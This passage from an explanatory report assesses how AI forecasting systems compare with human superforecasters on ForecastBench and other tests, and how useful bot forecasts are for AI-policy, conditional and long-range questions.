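| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
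| January 2026 | about 0.085 | 0.102 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |

Using the Brier Index instead of the Brier score moved the March projection to May 2027. Neither date deserves much weight, because the trend lines are fitted to a handful of models over about two years. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting a line, and don't account for progress speeding up or slowing down.

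By January, the best AI entries came from outside the institute. The institute's own leaderboard runs at that stage used simple prompts and gave the models no access to news. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds described the two leaders in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI gave its model Grok 4.20 each question and some search tools, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's scaffold split each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information and combined forecasts from two OpenAI models. The two entries scored the same, so on these questions Cassi's more elaborate scaffold did no better than a strong model with search and averaging.

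In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it could no longer distinguish the best systems from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, so chance could easily explain the gap. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These results do not establish parity, and at 0.14 a real difference is still quite plausible. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

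The July result is much stronger evidence than the near tie that Bridgewater reported for its AIA Forecaster in 2025, because the near tie came from a backtest.

Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement. In April, the best AI had an index of 75.8 on these questions, against the superforecasters' 80.3. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The average difficulty rose between April and August, but AI performance still improved after subtracting it. The best AI in April was about 0.002 worse than the market price on the due date, and Cassi's system in August was 0.022 better.

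In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. That count comes from a preliminary leaderboard, where entries appear after about ten days, and early rankings can change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April.

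Parity came earlier than the superforecasters expected. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median AI expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many superforecasters thought an early AI win would mean little because of how the benchmark works.

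### The 2024 human baseline

Good Judgment is the most persistent critic of the parity finding. It sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, companies and charities, so it would lose business if customers believed a cheap AI system was as good. In July 2026, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute had already listed this as a caveat, and agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable each year.

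The age of the superforecasters' forecasts does not by itself favour AI, because the institute scores them against what people and markets could have known at the time. But superforecasters may have improved since then, partly by using AI. Developers have also had two years to study the kinds of dataset question the institute asks, which the superforecasters first saw in 2024.

The small number of human forecasts is at least as serious a problem. Half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from 57 resolved market questions. Dominus gives a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.035 for their margin over the market, while the gap between them and Cassi's system is only about 0.005. Having AI systems answer thousands more questions would not reduce the uncertainty in the superforecasters' score.

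The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July finding in stating that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas they normally forecast in teams and revise their estimates as news arrives. The claim that they worked alone is only partly right, because they could talk to one another for roughly the second half of the nine days. But some questions had only three forecasts, and Good Judgment says that it normally assigns at least 16 people to a question. The lack of updating affects both sides, because an AI system's forecast for a round is also final. Allowing updates might help the humans, who are good at updating, or the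 AI systems, which can rerun a question every hour.

Another objection is that the comparison disadvantages AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that the comparison was between single models and the median of a group. A single superforecaster would probably have scored worse than the group's 0.081. This objection applies less to the 2026 leaders, which average several forecasts, although runs of similar models share more errors than different people do.

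However, more than 500 AI entries have forecast on ForecastBench, and as one superforecaster said in the institute's survey, some entry will eventually pass the human score by chance. Cassi's system was the best of many, so its true accuracy is probably a little lower than its score, and the p-value of 0.41 does not adjust for this.

Even a well-established tie between AI systems and superforecasters would apply only to a narrow range of questions. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and the outcomes of the AI systems' forecasts for several years ahead are not yet known. For half of the questions taken from prediction markets, the market price is already below 5% or above 95%. Good Judgment objects that some of the others, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are better suited to a sports database. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations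 with little data, and that language models have not matched its forecasters in a small sample of such work.

Wilson found no significant lead for Metaculus's Pros over bots in summer 2026, so Good Judgment's further claim that the Pros have beaten bots in every tournament "by a large margin" no longer holds.

### Copying the market price

The last major objection is that a system can do well on market questions by repeating the market price instead of forecasting. Bastani and colleagues found this themselves in October 2025. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. Its lead over other models on market questions was therefore little evidence of its own forecasting ability.

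Models forecast market questions much better when they are given the market price. The institute runs its own models with and without it, and Dominus calculates that they typically have a Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, so the typical model makes its forecast worse by departing from the price.

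In its July criticism, Good Judgment said that nobody had explored whether the leading systems forecast independently. Cassi had already explained its use of market prices to the institute. When its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. According to Bastani and colleagues, this improved Cassi's January score by nearly 0.01. Cassi's system therefore relies on the market, but copying market prices cannot account for its index of 76.6, because even the more accurate price on the due date would score only 72.3. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

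Dominus then tested whether any of 527 entries, including the superforecasters, had beaten the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because about 13 of 527 entries with no real advantage would appear to beat the market by luck.

The scores use the market price on the due date, ten days after the price that entrants saw, although Dominus presents this as a test against the earlier price. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so a system could improve on the price in its prompt and still fail the test. The result shows that no entry has clearly beaten an up-to-date market, which is a higher standard than beating the earlier price.

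Without the correction, only Cassi's entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already leading on many of the same questions, so its p-value of 0.004 overstates the evidence.

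The Financial Times made a more direct comparison, setting an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 beside those of the market and of superforecasters. The AI's forecasts came from a backtest with precautions against leakage. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did about as well as the market but no better, and its written explanation of one forecast included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet tell where the market was wrong. In 2025, its data journalist Joel Suss had reported that superforecasters were beating the market on these decisions for the third year running. Good Judgment's *'Superforecasters' tend to beat the market* excerpts his article.

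The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can cover only about 14 decisions, and many such decisions are hardly in doubt. Good Judgment's main example is September 2025, when its forecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, so the superforecasters had a perfect Brier score of 0, but a forecast of 92% would have done almost as well, with a score of 0.006.

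## Using automated forecasts for AI-risk and policy questions

Bots would be useful to governments even if they never became more accurate than people, because they are much cheaper and faster. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander points out, while a bot produces a forecast in minutes for a few dollars. An official could request forecasts on every bill before a legislature, and request new ones whenever the news changed.

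Anthony Vassalo helps run the forecasting programme at RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government. According to the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours, he said in September 2025 that human forecasters would take months just to make first forecasts on all the questions RAND tracks. He said a bot would only need to be as good as the crowd, not as good as a superforecaster. It could watch hundreds of questions, so he could save his best people for the ones that needed a closer look.

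Bots also give reasons and sources, so an official can check a claim or reject an assumption. But a convincing explanation does not make a forecast accurate. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that experts and language models share "a talent for plausible self-justification". He also argues that much of the value of a forecasting exercise comes from making experts and decision-makers think a problem through together. A ministry that only buys a probability does not get this benefit.

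### What people did with the technology in 2024 and 2025

There is little public evidence that governments or funders acted on bots' forecasts in 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety pitched FiveThirtyNine to policymakers, and Vassalo described what he would do with a reliable bot. Open Philanthropy paid companies to develop the technology, which is different from using the bots' forecasts to choose grants.

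The best-known work on AI risk by one of the startups is FutureSearch's contribution to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. FutureSearch (2025) said that the report included five of its major forecasts, among them when AI might fully automate software development and how much AI research might speed up.

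But people seem to have made the forecasts, though they may have used AI for research. The announcement credits FutureSearch's forecasters and AI experts. In a later forum post, Schwarz listed the contributors to the forecast of when AI would automate coding as two full-time forecasters, two contractors and himself. Neither account mentions a forecast made by a bot.

That forecast was about a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a leading laboratory's best engineer. The laboratory would also need to be able to run 30 copies of the AI per engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The forecasters first estimated when AI would match the best people on a benchmark of research tasks that take about eight hours. They then added time for each difference between the benchmark and real work.

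FutureSearch roughly agreed with the other authors about the benchmark but expected the later steps to take longer. For example, it allowed 18.3 months for AI to learn to work without automatic tests of its code, while they allowed 4.5. FutureSearch's median date was 2033, compared with 2030 for Eli Lifland and 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* breaks its forecast into steps, which lets a reader see which assumptions matter most. It assumes that neither governments nor developers slow AI down, so officials considering a slowdown would need a different forecast.

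### Turning AI strategy into questions

In early 2026, FutureSearch tried using AI to write the questions as well as answer them. A staff member wrote twelve broad questions about AI strategy, such as whether AI will concentrate power and wealth in a few hands. Language models broke these into narrower questions, then into ones precise enough to forecast. The staff member picked the three most promising for each broad question, 36 in total.

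Claude Opus then wrote ten research questions for each of the 36. The experimenter chose the five most interesting sets, and AI agents researched every question in them. Finally, a simple prompt turned the findings into probabilities.

Some of the questions were specific enough to be useful, such as whether a US federal court would strike down a state AI safety law by June 2028 because it conflicted with federal law. The models ruined others by writing about outdated AI systems or benchmarks that AI had already mastered, and often by setting deadlines too early to be interesting. The experimenter added an automatic step to fix these mistakes.

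The experimenter rated the models 9 out of 10 for finding important questions, but only 6.5 for both finding forecastable substitutes for broad questions and forecasting from evidence. These ratings are the impressions of one person, whose company hoped to raise grants for a larger version of the experiment. A human also chose the best questions at two stages, so the experiment shows what the models can do when a person helps select the questions.

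The experiment couldn't show whether the forecasts were accurate. The example questions have deadlines in 2027 or later, and the experimenter could only judge whether the probabilities looked reasonable.

An accurate forecast might still not answer the broader question behind it. To gauge whether countries will control dangerous AI together, the models generated a narrower question: whether the United States and China will set up a joint group by the end of 2027 to verify safety commitments. The two countries could set up such a group without it ever verifying anything. Good Judgment takes its question topics from decision-makers because it thinks forecasting risks becoming "a parlor game" otherwise.

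### Distant outcomes

Most of the live results cover weeks or months, while AI policy often depends on what happens over years. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to these longer periods. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models can make worse long-range forecasts than weaker ones when a quantity grows faster and faster and may then collapse.

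Researchers asked roughly 30 models to forecast a range of future values instead of a single probability. In one test, the models saw the early part of a simulated epidemic in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the growth. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was −0.62, where −1 would mean that every stronger model did worse than every weaker one. When the researchers replaced exponential growth with steady growth, the correlation was +0.61.

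Forecasts based on American measles records from 1928 to 1962 showed the same pattern. Stronger models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41), because they extended the growth too far, which raised the top of their ranges. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, its response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them. Its forecasts still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

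Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, a forecaster who expects 2,000 and one who expects two billion may both answer 95%. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts as answers to yes-or-no questions, the stronger models did better. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions.

The models in these tests worked mainly from numbers without context, so a bot that can search for context might do better. When the models were told which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, and from what date, the stronger ones again outperformed the weaker ones. Similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. The study did not cover AI progress, where people disagree about whether rapid growth will continue.

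Developers can find some errors without waiting years for outcomes by checking whether a bot's forecasts are consistent with each other. If a bot gives a treaty a 50% chance of being signed by 2028 but a 40% chance by 2030, at least one forecast must be wrong, because a treaty signed by 2028 is also signed by 2030. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies such checks to forecasts of stock returns several years ahead.

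The check does not show which one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses the same two percentages in an election example to show the danger of correcting forecasts mechanically. Changing both treaty forecasts to 45% would make them consistent. If the true chances are 40% by 2028 and 50% by 2030, both forecasts improve. If they are 30% and 40%, the 2030 forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

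### Conditional forecasts

Policymakers usually want to know what will happen if they act. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens, such as the chance of a serious AI accident if a government licenses developers. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic offer such forecasts.

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The models seemed not to fully understand the task. He gives no scores or number of questions, so the size of the gap is unclear. The finding fits the institute's 2024 results, in which models did worst on questions about pairs of events.

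The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they still thought the best superforecasters were ahead, and they were preparing a new test. A real-world record will build up slowly because nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, about nine in ten of these forecasts will go unscored.

### Why a correct conditional forecast can mislead

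A conditional forecast can be exactly right and still give the wrong impression of what a policy does. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and legislators are more likely to pass a safety law if it is dangerous. The numbers here are invented:

| | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 40% | 50% |
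| AI is fairly safe | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The law reduces the risk of an accident whether or not AI is dangerous. But if the law passes, there is an 80% chance that AI is dangerous, so the correct conditional forecast of an accident is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. If it does not pass, there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, so the forecast is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. Someone who read the difference between these forecasts as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that it nearly doubles the risk.

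To find the law's real effect, a forecaster has to keep the chance that AI is dangerous at 50% in both calculations. The risk is then 22.5% with the law and 30% without it. The danger of AI is a confounder, meaning it affects both the policy and the outcome.

Researchers at the institute suggested to Alexander that a bot could deal with confounders by forecasting each combination of circumstances separately. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but manageable for software. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method fails if the chosen circumstances leave out an important confounder. It can also hide part of a law's effect if they include something the law itself changes, such as the number of safety inspections.

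Researchers can check causal forecasts in a game because, unlike history, a game can be rerun. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They saved games at turn 60, changed one thing, and let the altered games continue. In one pilot they made a civilisation a republic, and in another they gave a civilisation 500 gold. Each of the nine models forecast the altered games better, on average, when given information about the change.

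Lee and colleagues also gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.169 without the condition and 0.165 with it, but worsened to 0.360 when the condition was the real change to a republic. The model was evidently responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if", though it forecast the results of that change badly. Lee and colleagues describe the two pilots as demonstrations.

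Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test in the same game, with eleven models and eleven kinds of change. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but were poor at predicting its size. The measure of size was:

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and the model predicts 25, the model gets the direction right but scores −0.5. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have done better by always predicting no effect. They also adjusted their forecasts as much for placebos (changes with little or no relevant effect) as for changes with real effects.

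Background knowledge helped, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored +0.13 when given tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. But the models best at ordinary forecasts of the game were not consistently best at predicting the effects of changes. A company's high rank on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence that its bot can compare policies. The game has fixed rules and computer-controlled players, so neither study shows how large the problem is in real politics.

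### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI policy often depend on how fast AI will improve, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

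Some experts told Alexander that such misses do not show a problem. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. At least one of 20 unrelated events like this has a 64% chance of happening, and people will remember that one. But AI questions are related, because faster progress than expected can make many forecasts too low at once. Ten related misses are therefore much weaker evidence of poor judgement than ten unrelated ones.

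Results from an earlier tournament for human forecasters have the same limitation. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, and AI experts gave 24.6%. This suggests that both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. But the measure leaves out advances that did not happen, so someone who gave every advance 100% would score best.

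AI experts do not always forecast better than superforecasters. Superforecasters predicted an earlier date than AI experts did for AI to overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, and even that date now looks too late.

These results mostly come from human forecasters. The overall scores from Metaculus and ForecastBench mix AI questions with all the others, so they don't show whether bots also tend to underestimate AI. Bots have been close to the best human forecasters for only about a year, so they don't yet have much of a record on long-range questions.

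Specialists change their minds quickly too. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's group moved its median date for fully automated software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An official planning around either date would have lost a year or more of preparation time in a single update.

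Alexander asked forecasting bots how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His own movement had recently put much of its money and effort into such a treaty. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he did not defer to the bots because the question was unlike the ones they had forecast well, and because AI experts had predicted AI better than superforecasters in the past. He admitted that it looked bad to reject the bots' forecasts the first time they challenged his views.

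His first reason is sound, but it would apply just as much if the bots had forecast 60%. The agreement between the two answers adds little, since both companies' systems can draw on the same models and news. The outcome probably won't show which forecast was better either, because if there is no treaty, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and about 0.0005.

A funder needs to know how much a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty, rather than just how likely the treaty is. Raising the chance from 1% to 3% might justify a large grant if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe, while a campaign for a treaty that is already likely might change nothing. This is a causal question, and the models did badly on causal questions in Freeciv. A published forecast could also affect the result by discouraging donors. Harford says more generally that predictions are often attempts to shape the future.

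### How much better forecasts can get

Better AI might fix some of these weaknesses, but people disagree about how much forecasting can improve. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error" because much of what happens depends on chance, and that human forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy. In a passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

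In the Brier score, this error is the term q(1 − q), where q is the event's true chance. No forecaster can change this term, but q depends on what a forecaster could know. An election that looks like a coin toss from public polls may be fairly predictable to someone with better data or a better model of voters. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have little such advantage left to find.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves offers evidence that AI has little room to outperform people at forecasting. In a 2010 study of American football, baseball and film revenue, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than polls or very simple statistical models. He compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather, and expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting. Unlike Narayanan and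 Kapoor, he thinks AI will far surpass people at most other things.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. The markets' typical error was about 3% smaller than the simple model's in sport and 6% smaller for films. He calculated that in football the market's advantage over the simple model was still half as large as the benefit of knowing how good the two teams were.

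Reeves and his co-authors tested the point about even matches by looking at football games between winning and losing teams. The leading market's advantage was still small in these unequal games. Its typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a model using only home advantage and past results.

Alexander also argues that geopolitics is more predictable than sport. Metaculus's Pros beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.13 on the Brier score, compared with 0.04 for markets in sport. But 50% is a very weak standard for questions about proposed events, most of which do not happen. If 18.8% of events happen, as in one of the Metaculus bot tournaments, a constant forecast of 18.8% scores 0.153, which beats the constant 50% by 0.097. Much of the Pros' lead could therefore come from a simple rule, which is close to what Reeves found in sport.

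Alexander also made rough estimates of the ceiling for AI forecasting, on a scale where the Pros score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He got 56 by assuming that AI's lead over people would match the markets' lead over simple models in Reeves's study. He got 65 from the lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters, and 85 from the lead of chess computers over people. If a market gave 50% to an event that was going to happen, AIs with these scores would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

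He describes some of the inputs as napkin maths, and the analogy with chess is especially loose because a chess player can see the whole board. Even the highest estimate would leave a policymaker far from certain. The near ties of 2026 fit both views, since AI would draw level with the best people whether it was about to pass them or was near a ceiling and would stay level. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass people and expects decisive results within two years.
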